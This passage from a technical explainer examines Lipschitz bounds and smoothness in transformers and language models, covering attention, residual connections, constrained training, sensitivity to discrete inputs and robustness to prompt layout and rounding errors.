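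Normalisation also raises the bound, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small changes when the entries of a token are nearly equal. This magnification would have no limit, so software adds a small number ε to the variance before taking the square root. The slope is then at most 1/√ε, or about 316 for the common choice of ε = 10⁻⁵. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) counts LayerNorm among the Lipschitz parts of a transformer, which is true only when ε is added. Twenty-four normalisation layers can contribute a factor of 316²⁴, or about 10⁶⁰, to a product bound, although real tokens rarely come close to the worst case.

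### Sequence length

For tokens of length at most R, Castin and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of one attention head is at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

where V is the value matrix and A combines the query and key matrices with the division by √k. The bound grows as √n. Language models that generate text use masked attention, in which each token gives weight only to itself and earlier tokens, and a similar bound with the same growth applies to them.

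The √n growth comes from tokens that many positions attend to at once. Suppose all n = 100 positions in a sequence put their whole attention weight on the same token. If that token moves by a distance δ, all 100 outputs move by δ, and the Euclidean length of the total change is √100 × δ, or 10δ. If we instead measure a change by its largest size at any one position, the input and the output both change by δ, so the factor √n depends on the choice of norm.

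Castin and colleagues also prove that the Lipschitz constant grows as √n in the worst case, for every sequence length that occurs in practice. Their upper bound has the correct growth rate, but this does not make it tight. If ‖V‖ = 1 and ‖A‖R² = 100, the upper bound for 1,000 tokens is about 11,000, while their general lower bound is only about 16. Another upper bound does not depend on sequence length, but it grows exponentially with R² and is about 10⁸⁹ in this example.

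*How Smooth Is Attention?* measured the local Lipschitz constant of individual attention layers on real text, using power iteration on the Jacobian. The passages were 2 to 100 tokens long and came from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. In BERT, a language model from 2018, and in a GPT-2 model with random weights, the constant grew roughly as n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens. At that rate, going from 2 to 100 tokens multiplies the constant by 2.7, whereas √n growth would multiply it by 7.1.

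In trained GPT-2, by contrast, the local constant could grow faster than √n, apparently because tokens were larger after normalisation in longer passages. This does not contradict the theorem, which holds R fixed, but it means that n^(1/4) is not a general law for text. The passages were also very short by current standards, so the measurements are weak evidence about sequences of 100,000 tokens.

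Artificial inputs in which one token differed sharply from the others did produce √n growth. Castin and colleagues fed these inputs directly to the attention layers, so there may be no text that produces them. For the random GPT-2, they also had to use token vectors with length around 100, compared with 27.7 on real text.

### Bounds that use the attention weights

A bound based only on matrix norms and token lengths ignores how a head distributes its weights on a given input. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, include this information. They bound the spectral norm of a head's Jacobian by

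‖V‖ × (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ × m).

Here X is the matrix of tokens, P is the matrix of attention weights, and m is the largest spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian at any position. The value of m depends on how the weights are spread.

| Weights at a position | Norm of the softmax Jacobian |
|---|---|
| All on one token | 0 |
| Equal across 196 tokens | 0.005 |
| 0.9 on one token, 0.1 on another | 0.18 |
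| Half each on two tokens | 0.5 |

An attention head is most sensitive when it splits its attention equally between two tokens. The bound can grow in proportion to n, which is faster than √n. But in a large image transformer with 196 tokens, it was tighter on average than earlier bounds over 5,000 photographs, because m was often small.

Yudin and colleagues also turned m into a training penalty, which lowered the Jacobian norm of nearly the whole network on test images. Robustness improved modestly. On CIFAR-100, one version of the penalty raised accuracy under a four-step gradient attack of 4/255 from 13.1% to 18.9%, but lowered clean accuracy from 91.1% to 88.8%. Under a version of AutoAttack with a limit of 2/255, accuracy rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%.

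The three-token example suggests a reason to be cautious about such penalties. With R = 100, moving the first token to 0.2 puts almost all the weight on R, so the output is about 100 and its slope is only 0.00002. At zero, a short distance away, the slope is still 6,667. Pushing the weights towards a single token can therefore flatten the network at the training examples without removing the steep region between them.

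### Residual connections

In a transformer, each attention layer and each feedforward network that follows it is a block with a residual connection, which adds the block's output to its input to give x + block(x). If the block has a Lipschitz constant of L, the sum has a constant of at most 1 + L. It can reach this limit because the changes in x and block(x) can point in the same direction. For example, a block that returns its input unchanged has a constant of 1, and adding its output to x gives 2x, which has a constant of 2. A stack of 24 residual connections with 1-Lipschitz blocks can therefore have a constant of 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

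Tim Large and colleagues proposed a weighted average in 2024 to prevent this growth. With N connections, each computes

((N − 1)/N) × x + (1/N) × block(x).

If every block is 1-Lipschitz, the whole stack is 1-Lipschitz at any depth. If each block has a Lipschitz constant of L, each of the N connections multiplies the bound by 1 + (L − 1)/N. With 24 connections, the bound for the whole stack is about 2.7 when L = 2 and about 2,100 when L = 10. Averaging therefore keeps the bound small only if the blocks stay close to 1-Lipschitz.

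### Holding down the weights of a transformer

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, used this average to train transformers while keeping their Lipschitz bounds limited throughout. They removed normalisation layers and divided the attention scores by k instead of √k. Dividing by k makes attention 1-Lipschitz as long as every query, key and value has a root mean square of at most 1. They measured the size of a change by its largest root mean square at any position, so the factor √n does not arise.

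The remaining task was to limit the weight matrices. Spectral normalisation shrinks even the singular values already within the limit, whereas Newhouse and colleagues' spectral soft cap mainly reduces the large ones. The soft cap replaces each singular value s with t = s − αs³, and then replaces t with t + αt³. For α = 0.1, a singular value of 2 falls to 1.37, while one of 0.5 falls only to 0.499. The algorithm does not need to compute the singular values, because W − αWWᵀW applies the first step to all of them at once. Their spectral hard cap more closely approximates capping every singular value at the limit.

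The training algorithm affects how well these methods work. Muon, a recent alternative to Adam, makes the singular values of each update roughly equal, which limits the update's spectral norm to the learning rate η. If weight decay also shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − λη at every step, their spectral norm cannot grow past 1/λ, because at that size decay removes as much as an update can add. With λ = 0.1, for example, the norm is at most 10. Adam's updates have no such limit. For Adam, Newhouse and colleagues designed the spectral hammer, which resets only the largest singular value after each step, so other singular values can still grow past the limit. Across 2,400 training runs on small image networks and small transformers, Muon gave lower loss and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay.

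### Two image networks with equal accuracy

Newhouse and colleagues compared two small fully connected networks that each classified about 45% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The network trained with Muon and the spectral soft cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay. On 2,000 test images, the network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as adversarial perturbations grew. The average probability it assigned to the correct class started lower but fell more slowly.

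An input has 3,072 numbers and an output has ten, so converting from root mean squares to Euclidean lengths multiplies both bounds by √(10/3,072), giving 0.87 and 435. Robustness also depends on the margins, and the smoother network was less confident, so the 500-fold difference in bounds doesn't mean that it is 500 times more robust. The two networks differed in training algorithm and learning rate as well as in the weight constraint, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the lower bound.

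### From Shakespeare to internet text

A transformer with 2 million weights predicted the next character in the works of Shakespeare with 60% accuracy and had a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a widely used baseline that was larger and trained for longer, though perhaps not carefully tuned. The transformer with the best loss, 1.20, had a bound of 6.02. These transformers had only three pairs of attention and feedforward blocks, so the bound had few blocks across which to compound.

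The larger test trained a model with 145 million weights on text from the internet. The baseline came from a competition to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible. The table gives next-token accuracy on held-out text and the largest activation value in the model. The weight limits apply to the spectral norm, rescaled to match the root-mean-square measure.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
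|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Weight norms up to 8, hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 71 |
| Weight norms up to 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight norms up to 8, spectral normalisation | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
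| Weight norms up to 16, spectral normalisation | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 had a loss of 5.05, which corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 156 for the correct token, compared with 1 in 27 for the baseline. Matching the baseline took a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text.

The weight limits did keep training stable when Newhouse and colleagues removed the normalisation layers, whereas training diverged when they removed both. In 2025, Moonshot AI also limited the query and key weights of a trillion-parameter language model to stop its attention scores from exploding during training. This kind of stability does not require a small overall Lipschitz bound.

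The models constrained by spectral normalisation exceeded their weight limits by around 10% because the method used only two rounds of power iteration. A valid bound must therefore use accurately measured norms instead of the intended limits.

LipsFormer is an image transformer that Xianbiao Qi and colleagues introduced in 2023. It replaces LayerNorm with a version that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, divides queries and keys by their lengths, and multiplies each residual block's output by a small learned factor. It sets the weight norms at the start of training but does not limit them afterwards. The official code sets ε to zero when dividing by the lengths, which may rule out any finite bound, so Newhouse and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ when they trained their own version on text.

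Their bound for LipsFormer may be too low. They set the variable N in the formula to 128, the size of an attention head, but in Nair's statement of the same theorem N is the sequence length, so longer sequences would give a larger bound. Nair's sharper constant for softmax removes a factor of 2 from two of the formula's three terms. Over twelve attention layers, that lowers the bound by a factor of at most 4,096, from about 10¹³⁰ to no less than about 10¹²⁶.

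### Is the bound loose or the function steep?

Most of the 264 orders of magnitude probably come from looseness in the bound. The calculation limits the size of the internal signals, then uses those limits to bound the slope of each attention layer. In the model with weight norms up to 16, a feedforward block can magnify a signal up to 227 times, and even after the weighted average, the limit on signal size grows by a factor of about 10.4 per block. The twelve feedforward blocks alone raise it above 10¹². The slope of attention depends on the square of the signal size, so the bounds for later layers become enormous.

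However, no activation exceeded 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, which Newhouse and colleagues take as a sign that their bound may be loose. Replacing the proven activation limits with 160 would make the bound much smaller, but it would no longer be proven to hold for all inputs. The same formulas would still give a value above 10⁷⁰ because, like the product of spectral norms, they assume that every block magnifies exactly the direction that the previous blocks magnified most.

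Small activations do not prove that a function is smooth. For example, sin(1,000,000x) never exceeds 1, but its slope reaches a million. Measuring the model's Jacobian on real text, as Castin and colleagues did for single layers, would give more direct evidence, but only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

A slope near 10²⁶⁴ would have no practical meaning anyway. Adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so if the smallest possible change to such an input moved the output by 1,000, the measured slope would be only about 10¹⁰.

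The poor accuracy of the model with a bound of 10 suggests that useful transformers need some steepness. If queries and keys have a root mean square of at most 1 and the scores are divided by the query and key dimension k, every score lies between −1 and 1. Among 1,000 tokens, no token can then receive more than 0.73% of the attention. For one token to receive 90%, its score must be about 9 higher than all the others. An attention head that can select one token and switch to another when the input changes must be fairly steep somewhere between those inputs.

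Accurate language models with Lipschitz constants of 10 or less may still exist. Limiting all the weight norms to 1 also excludes many smooth functions, because the product bound can be far above the true constant. The model with a bound of 10 may have a constant well below 10. An architecture that excludes fewer smooth functions might reach higher accuracy under the same limit.

### What Lipschitz transformers can represent

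Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, study such an architecture mathematically. Their attention layer keeps the set of other tokens, called the context, fixed and updates a token x by subtraction:

x − η × (weighted average of Ay over the tokens y in the context).

The weight on each y is proportional to exp(x · Ay), and η is a positive step size. The value matrix must equal A, which makes the layer a step of gradient descent on a convex function. The layer's Jacobian with respect to x is I − ηH, where H is the covariance matrix of the vectors Ay under the attention weights. The eigenvalues of H lie between 0 and the largest squared length of any Ay. If η is at most 2 divided by that squared length, the eigenvalues of I − ηH lie between −1 and 1, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz in x.

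With the context 0, R and −R and A = 1, the step size η can be at most 2/R², which is 0.0002 for R = 100. The slope at x = 0 is 1 − 2ηR²/3, so it stays between −1/3 and 1 for every R. The variance that made ordinary attention steep is still present, but the smaller step size offsets it.

Furuya and colleagues prove that transformers built from these layers and similar feedforward layers can approximate a large class of functions to any accuracy. The functions must be 1-Lipschitz in the updated token and C-Lipschitz in the context, for any chosen C. The theorem measures changes in the context by the average distance its tokens have to move, and the result does not depend on the number of tokens. Rescaling the output extends the result to functions that are steeper in the updated token. Attention therefore does not, in general, conflict with a limited Lipschitz constant.

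The theorem is still far from a method for training language models. It proves that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training will find it or that its size will be reasonable. It also covers only functions with a single output, whereas a language model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. The proof does not carry over directly because it combines functions by taking the larger or smaller of two outputs, and vectors have no natural order.

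Certifying the result would also be difficult. The permitted step size in each layer depends on the range of tokens that can reach it, which Furuya and colleagues say is generally hard to estimate. Their construction places no limits on the individual maps at the start and end of the network, but includes only complete networks that satisfy the Lipschitz limits. An algorithm that adjusts the weights freely could therefore produce a network outside the permitted class. Furuya and colleagues discuss an anonymous 2026 submission that builds a 1-Lipschitz attention layer from a related idea, and call for designs whose constants are easier to bound in practice.

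## What does smoothness mean for a language model, whose inputs are words?

Lipschitz bounds and slope penalties assume that an input can change by an arbitrarily small amount, but the smallest possible change to a text replaces, inserts or deletes a whole token. A language model looks up each token in a table of vectors, called embeddings, and computes its output from those vectors. Almost all of the space between the embeddings corresponds to no text.

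### Distance between texts

The sentences "The drug is now approved" and "The drug is not approved" differ by one token. If the embeddings of "now" and "not" are a distance of 1 apart, a model that correctly scores the sentences 1 and −1 must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 2.

Suppose someone adds a blank line at the top of a 100-token text. Every other token shifts along by one place, so nearly every position holds a different token. If the input at each position changes by a distance of 1, the whole input changes by √100, or 10. The answer should stay the same, but a Lipschitz constant of 2 allows the score to change by up to 20. Counting edits instead of measuring distances doesn't help, because the blank line and the "not" are each a single edit. Any constant that lets "not" reverse the answer also lets the blank line reverse it.

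A correct model has to be steep for one of these changes and flat for the other, which a single constant cannot express. Leen's penalty for small rotations comes closer to what is needed, because it flattens the output only in chosen directions. But it relies on a distortion that can shrink towards zero, and a text edit such as adding a blank line cannot be made arbitrarily small.

Embedding distance is also an unreliable guide to meaning. Training tends to place tokens close together if they occur in similar contexts, and opposites such as "hot" and "cold" often do.

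Certificates have the same problem. In the drug example, no model can classify both sentences correctly with a certified radius above 0.5, half the distance between them. If all tokens are at least 1 apart, a certificate of radius 0.5 around a text would be valid but would cover no other text that a user could type.

### Average sensitivity

Strings of ones and zeros are the simplest discrete inputs. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, write the two bits as 1 and −1 and measure how strongly a function f depends on them. For a string x of n bits, the sensitivity is

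s(x) = ¼ Σᵢ (f(x) − f(x with bit i flipped))².

The average sensitivity is the mean of s(x) over all strings of length n. Flipping a bit changes its value by 2, so the slope along that bit is half the change in the output. Average sensitivity is therefore a discrete counterpart of the Tikhonov penalty on squared slope.

| Function | Average sensitivity for 101 bits | Growth with length n |
|---|---|---|
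| Parity: is the number of ones odd? | 101 | n |
| Majority: which bit is more common? | 8.0 | about √n |
| First bit | 1 | none |
| Mean of the bits | 0.0099 | 1/n |

Parity is the extreme case, because flipping any bit of any string reverses the answer. Majority depends on a given bit only if the other 100 are evenly split, which happens for 8% of strings.

The Lipschitz constant does not reflect these differences. Two strings that differ in k places are 2√k apart, and a yes-or-no answer changes by at most 2. The ratio of the change in answer to the distance is largest for a single flip, where it equals 1, so parity, majority and the first bit all have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 on the set of strings. A function can also compute parity without being steep between the strings. For example, the half-distance score that separated two classes in an earlier section is 1-Lipschitz everywhere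 and gives the correct parity for every string.

A function with low average sensitivity can still be very sensitive at some inputs. For example, if a string has 51 ones and 50 zeros, flipping any of the ones changes the majority.

### Why transformers rarely learn parity

When an attention head spreads its weight evenly over n tokens, changing one token changes its output by only about 1/n. Earlier theory extended this limit to whole transformers without LayerNorm. The limit explains why parity is hard for transformers, but it also implies that recognising a string by its first bit should be hard, and transformers learn that easily. LayerNorm can get around the limit by magnifying small differences. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak used this to construct a transformer that computes parity, but they could not reach such a solution by training.

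Hahn and Rofin explain the gap between what a transformer can represent and what it learns. They prove that a factor based on the size of the weights, multiplied by the average squared magnification from LayerNorm, must be at least about

average sensitivity / √n,

apart from logarithms and a small correction. For parity this is √n, so going from 100 bits to 10,000 raises the requirement about tenfold. For the other three functions it does not grow.

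A solution that depends on such magnification is fragile. Suppose a wide transformer computes parity exactly, and we shift all its weights by a tiny random amount. On long enough strings, its mean squared error is then close to 1 or more. A model that answers 0 to every string has an error of 1, so the shifted model is about as inaccurate, or worse. Solutions for parity are therefore isolated points among the possible weights, and training is unlikely to find one.

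In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, random changes to the weights did more damage to networks trained on parity as the strings got longer. The damage was orders of magnitude smaller for the other three functions and hardly grew with length. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on part of a random yes-or-no function of ten bits. When the trained networks filled in the remaining strings, the resulting function was less sensitive than the original.

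Parity becomes easy if the model writes down intermediate results. After each bit, it records the parity so far, which depends only on that bit and the previous record. Each step has low sensitivity however long the string is, and networks trained this way remained stable at lengths of around 300.

The theorem describes the loss around a solution for very long inputs, not how training proceeds. It also covers only encoders, in which every token can attend to every other, whereas most current language models use masked attention. A preference for low sensitivity helps only if the task has low sensitivity too. This is plausible for much ordinary text, in which few words reverse the meaning of the rest.

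### Smoothness penalties on embeddings

Embeddings are continuous, so the penalties from earlier sections can apply to them directly. In *SMART*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT with a penalty like the one in virtual adversarial training. It measures the largest change in the predicted probabilities when every entry of the embeddings can change by up to 10⁻⁵. SMART also penalises updates that change the model's predictions too much, so the model changes more gradually during fine-tuning.

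In two of the test tasks, MNLI and RTE, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives accuracy with each part of the method used separately.

| Fine-tuning method | MNLI, 393,000 training examples | RTE, 2,500 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 63.5% |
| Smoothness penalty only | 85.4% | 71.2% |
| Restraint on updates only | 84.8% | 70.8% |
| Both | 85.6% | 71.2% |

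On MNLI, the smoothness penalty accounts for most of a small gain. On RTE the gain is large, but either part alone produces nearly all of it. The RTE development set has 277 examples, so the difference between 71.2% and 70.8% is one example. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the two parts complement each other, but on RTE they look more like substitutes. Both limit how far a large model can adapt to a small data set. A perturbation of 10⁻⁵ is far too small to turn one token into another, so the penalty controls the slope at each text and does not directly test the model on other texts.

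### Noise on embeddings

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added random noise to the embeddings while fine-tuning models to follow instructions. They draw every entry of the noise evenly from −1 to 1 and multiply it by

α / √(Ld),

where L is the number of tokens, d is the number of entries per embedding and α sets the strength. The noise on the whole sequence then has a length of about α/√3 however long the text is. With α = 5, this is 2.9 in total, or 0.29 per token for a text of 100 tokens. For 400 tokens it is only 0.14 per token. By Bishop's small-noise calculation, the equivalent slope penalty is a quarter as strong for the longer text.

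The main test used 805 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 compared an answer from LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-weight model, with one from an older OpenAI model. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose LLaMA-2's answer after LLaMA-2 was fine-tuned on each data set.

| Fine-tuning data | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.8% | 64.7% |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.3% | 79.6% |
| ShareGPT | 68.7% | 76.3% |
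| OpenPlatypus | 62.0% | 70.6% |

A 70-billion-weight model improved from 75.0% to 88.8%. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same, so the noise affected the way the models answered more than it affected their knowledge. The answers also became longer, and both human and automatic judges tend to prefer long answers. Jain and colleagues argue that length cannot explain the whole gain, but the added length makes the size of the gain hard to interpret.

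They found better evidence that the noise reduced overfitting. On Alpaca, the model trained with noise had clearly higher loss on its training data but slightly lower loss on a different data set, and it repeated less of the wording of its training answers. This agrees with the earlier finding that smoothness helps most when a model would otherwise fit accidental details. However, these experiments did not measure either model's slope, so they do not show that greater smoothness caused the improvement.

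More recent work penalises slope inside the network as well. In *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, Jukić (2025) developed JACHESS, which penalises the first and second derivatives of a model's layers. It estimates both with random vectors, much as Hoffman and colleagues estimated the Jacobian, and adjusts each layer's penalty to how smooth that layer was before fine-tuning. Jukić reports better accuracy and calibration on GLUE, the collection of language tasks that includes MNLI and RTE. The models also became more robust to small changes in the embeddings and to the removal of individual words. Robustness to missing words is more relevant to real text, because users can leave words out.

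### Layout and typing errors

A prompt's layout often affects the answer, though it should not. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on classification tasks. They changed either the template around the question or the text itself, adding typing errors, markup and unusual characters. For each task, they used 200 examples and 200 random variations of each example.

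Zhou and colleagues trace much of the damage to a systematic shift. Averaged over many harmless changes to a prompt, a model's scores move in a particular direction rather than scattering around their original values. The curvature term in Bishop's expansion comes from the same kind of shift. Zhou and colleagues predict the shift from the model's internal signals and subtract it from the scores. They fit the prediction by ridge regression, using pairs of clean and altered prompts but no correct answers.

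| Model | Change to the prompt | Accuracy lost | Share of loss recovered | Effect of correction on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Layout | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Olmo | Layout | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Qwen | Layout | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Llama | Text | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Olmo | Text | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Qwen | Text | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

The losses are relative to accuracy on clean prompts, averaged over tasks. They overstate the typical damage, because Zhou and colleagues selected tasks on which the changes lowered accuracy by more than 1%. For Llama and layout, the share recovered had a standard deviation of 97 percentage points across tasks, so the correction probably lowered accuracy on some of them.

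In preliminary tests on tasks with short written answers, they corrected signals inside Qwen instead of its final scores. Altered text lowered its accuracy on arithmetic problems by 34 percentage points. Correcting the signals at layer 8 recovered 69% of this loss, but correcting them at layer 32 made the results worse.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that reducing the Lipschitz constant cannot ensure robustness when the systematic shift is large. Suppose a score has Lipschitz constant γ and n inputs, each of which changes by at most c. For m examples at once, they show that the score moves by at most

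C + cγ √(2n ln(2m/φ))

with probability 1 − φ, where C is a limit on the average shift. They treat C and γ as separate causes, but the two are linked. If γ refers to Euclidean distance, the score can never move by more than cγ√n, and neither can its average. Making γ small therefore makes the shift small as well. With the 70 examples and 95% confidence of one of their experiments, the second term alone is four times this simple limit.

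The argument does hold for a second version of the bound, which uses the variance of the change in score instead of a Lipschitz constant. If a score falls by exactly 3 after every change of layout, that variance is zero, but the score is not robust.

### A Lipschitz-guided optimiser

In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study whether language models can learn "impossible languages", such as English with its words in reverse order. They also propose the Lipschitz-Optimizer. After each ordinary training step, it shrinks the weights, caps the singular values of every weight matrix and pulls the weights towards their starting values.

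The table shows the perplexity of Llama models on held-out text. A perplexity of 5 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 5, so lower is better. The last column comes from the paper's main experiments, which used Llama-3.2 with 3 billion weights.

| Language | Ordinary optimiser | Lipschitz-Optimizer | Ordinary optimiser, main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens shuffled by a fixed rule | 7.37 | 6.97 | 6.01 |
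| Tokens shuffled at random | 9.38 | 9.02 | 8.44 |
| Part of each sentence reversed | 5.47 | 5.11 | 4.49 |
| Whole sentence reversed | 5.07 | 4.81 | 4.18 |
| Verb marker four tokens late | 5.35 | 5.02 | 4.49 |
| Verb marker four words late | 6.11 | 5.73 | 5.07 |

The Lipschitz-Optimizer lowers perplexity by 4% to 7%, slightly more than the 3% to 5% that Jia and colleagues state. However, the ordinary optimiser did even better in the main experiments, so the new optimiser may speed up early training without improving the final model. Jia and colleagues also say it makes some impossible languages easier to learn than the natural versions, but they trained the natural versions only with the ordinary optimiser.

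The explanation in terms of smoothness is weak. They treat a scrambled sentence as the original plus a perturbation, and argue that the perturbation affects a smoother model less. But reversing a sentence changes the next token, so a model that kept the same prediction would be wrong. They did not measure a Lipschitz constant, and pulling the weights towards their starting values could produce the gain by itself, much as restraining the updates did in SMART.

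Their supporting lemma is also false. According to the lemma, the Lipschitz constant of a language model is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms and its activation functions' Lipschitz constants, even with residual connections. But residual connections raise this limit, as explained in the previous section. If each of 24 layers halves its input and adds the result back to that input, the true constant is 1.5²⁴, or about 17,000, while the lemma gives a limit of 0.00000006.

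### Rounding errors in large models

Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so even the embeddings can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) measured how tiny changes to an embedding spread through Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They divided the size of the change in the final internal vector, from which the model computes its token scores, by the size of the change in the input.

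How the output responds to a change in the input depends on the size of the change. Below about 10⁻¹⁰, rounding removes the change and the output stays identical to the last bit. Slightly above that threshold, rounding errors dominate, and the output jumps by similar amounts whichever direction the input moves in. For much larger changes, such as 0.1, the output follows the Jacobian, changing more when the input moves along directions with larger singular values. Higher precision moves these thresholds but does not remove them.

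On one set of questions, the slope between neighbouring inputs averaged 8.8 million for Llama, but the median was zero. The function behaves like a staircase with very small steps. If the input moves by 10⁻¹² and the output jumps by 10⁻⁵, the measured slope is 10 million, although the output has hardly changed. In this test the final vector never moved by more than 0.015 on average, and the most likely token's score stayed at least 0.5 above the runner-up's. For the other three combinations of model and prompts, the lead did not change to four decimal places.

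Averaging reduces the effect of rounding on the measured slope. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the Jacobian's largest singular value was 615, but a single measurement along that direction gave over 900. When Islam and colleagues added noise of size 10⁻⁹ and averaged the outputs, the estimate settled near 600 with 100 samples.

Of the 4,096 singular values, the second largest was 387 and the fiftieth was 31. A step in a random direction therefore typically grows by a factor of between 12 and 53, compared with 615 in the worst direction. These factors compare vectors of different scales, so relative errors do not necessarily grow by as much. They also describe only one prompt, and the function may be steeper at other inputs. Still, 615 is far below the bound of 10²⁶⁴ proven for a much smaller transformer.

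Rounding matters when two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues constructed such a tie and moved the embedding in steps of 10⁻¹⁰. The winning token changed between neighbouring points about 16% of the time. They suggest that such instability causes many failures in systems where several language models work together, but they did not test such a system. In a long answer, a rounding error at a single near-tie can change one token, and everything after it may then differ, because the model reads each token it has written before choosing the next.
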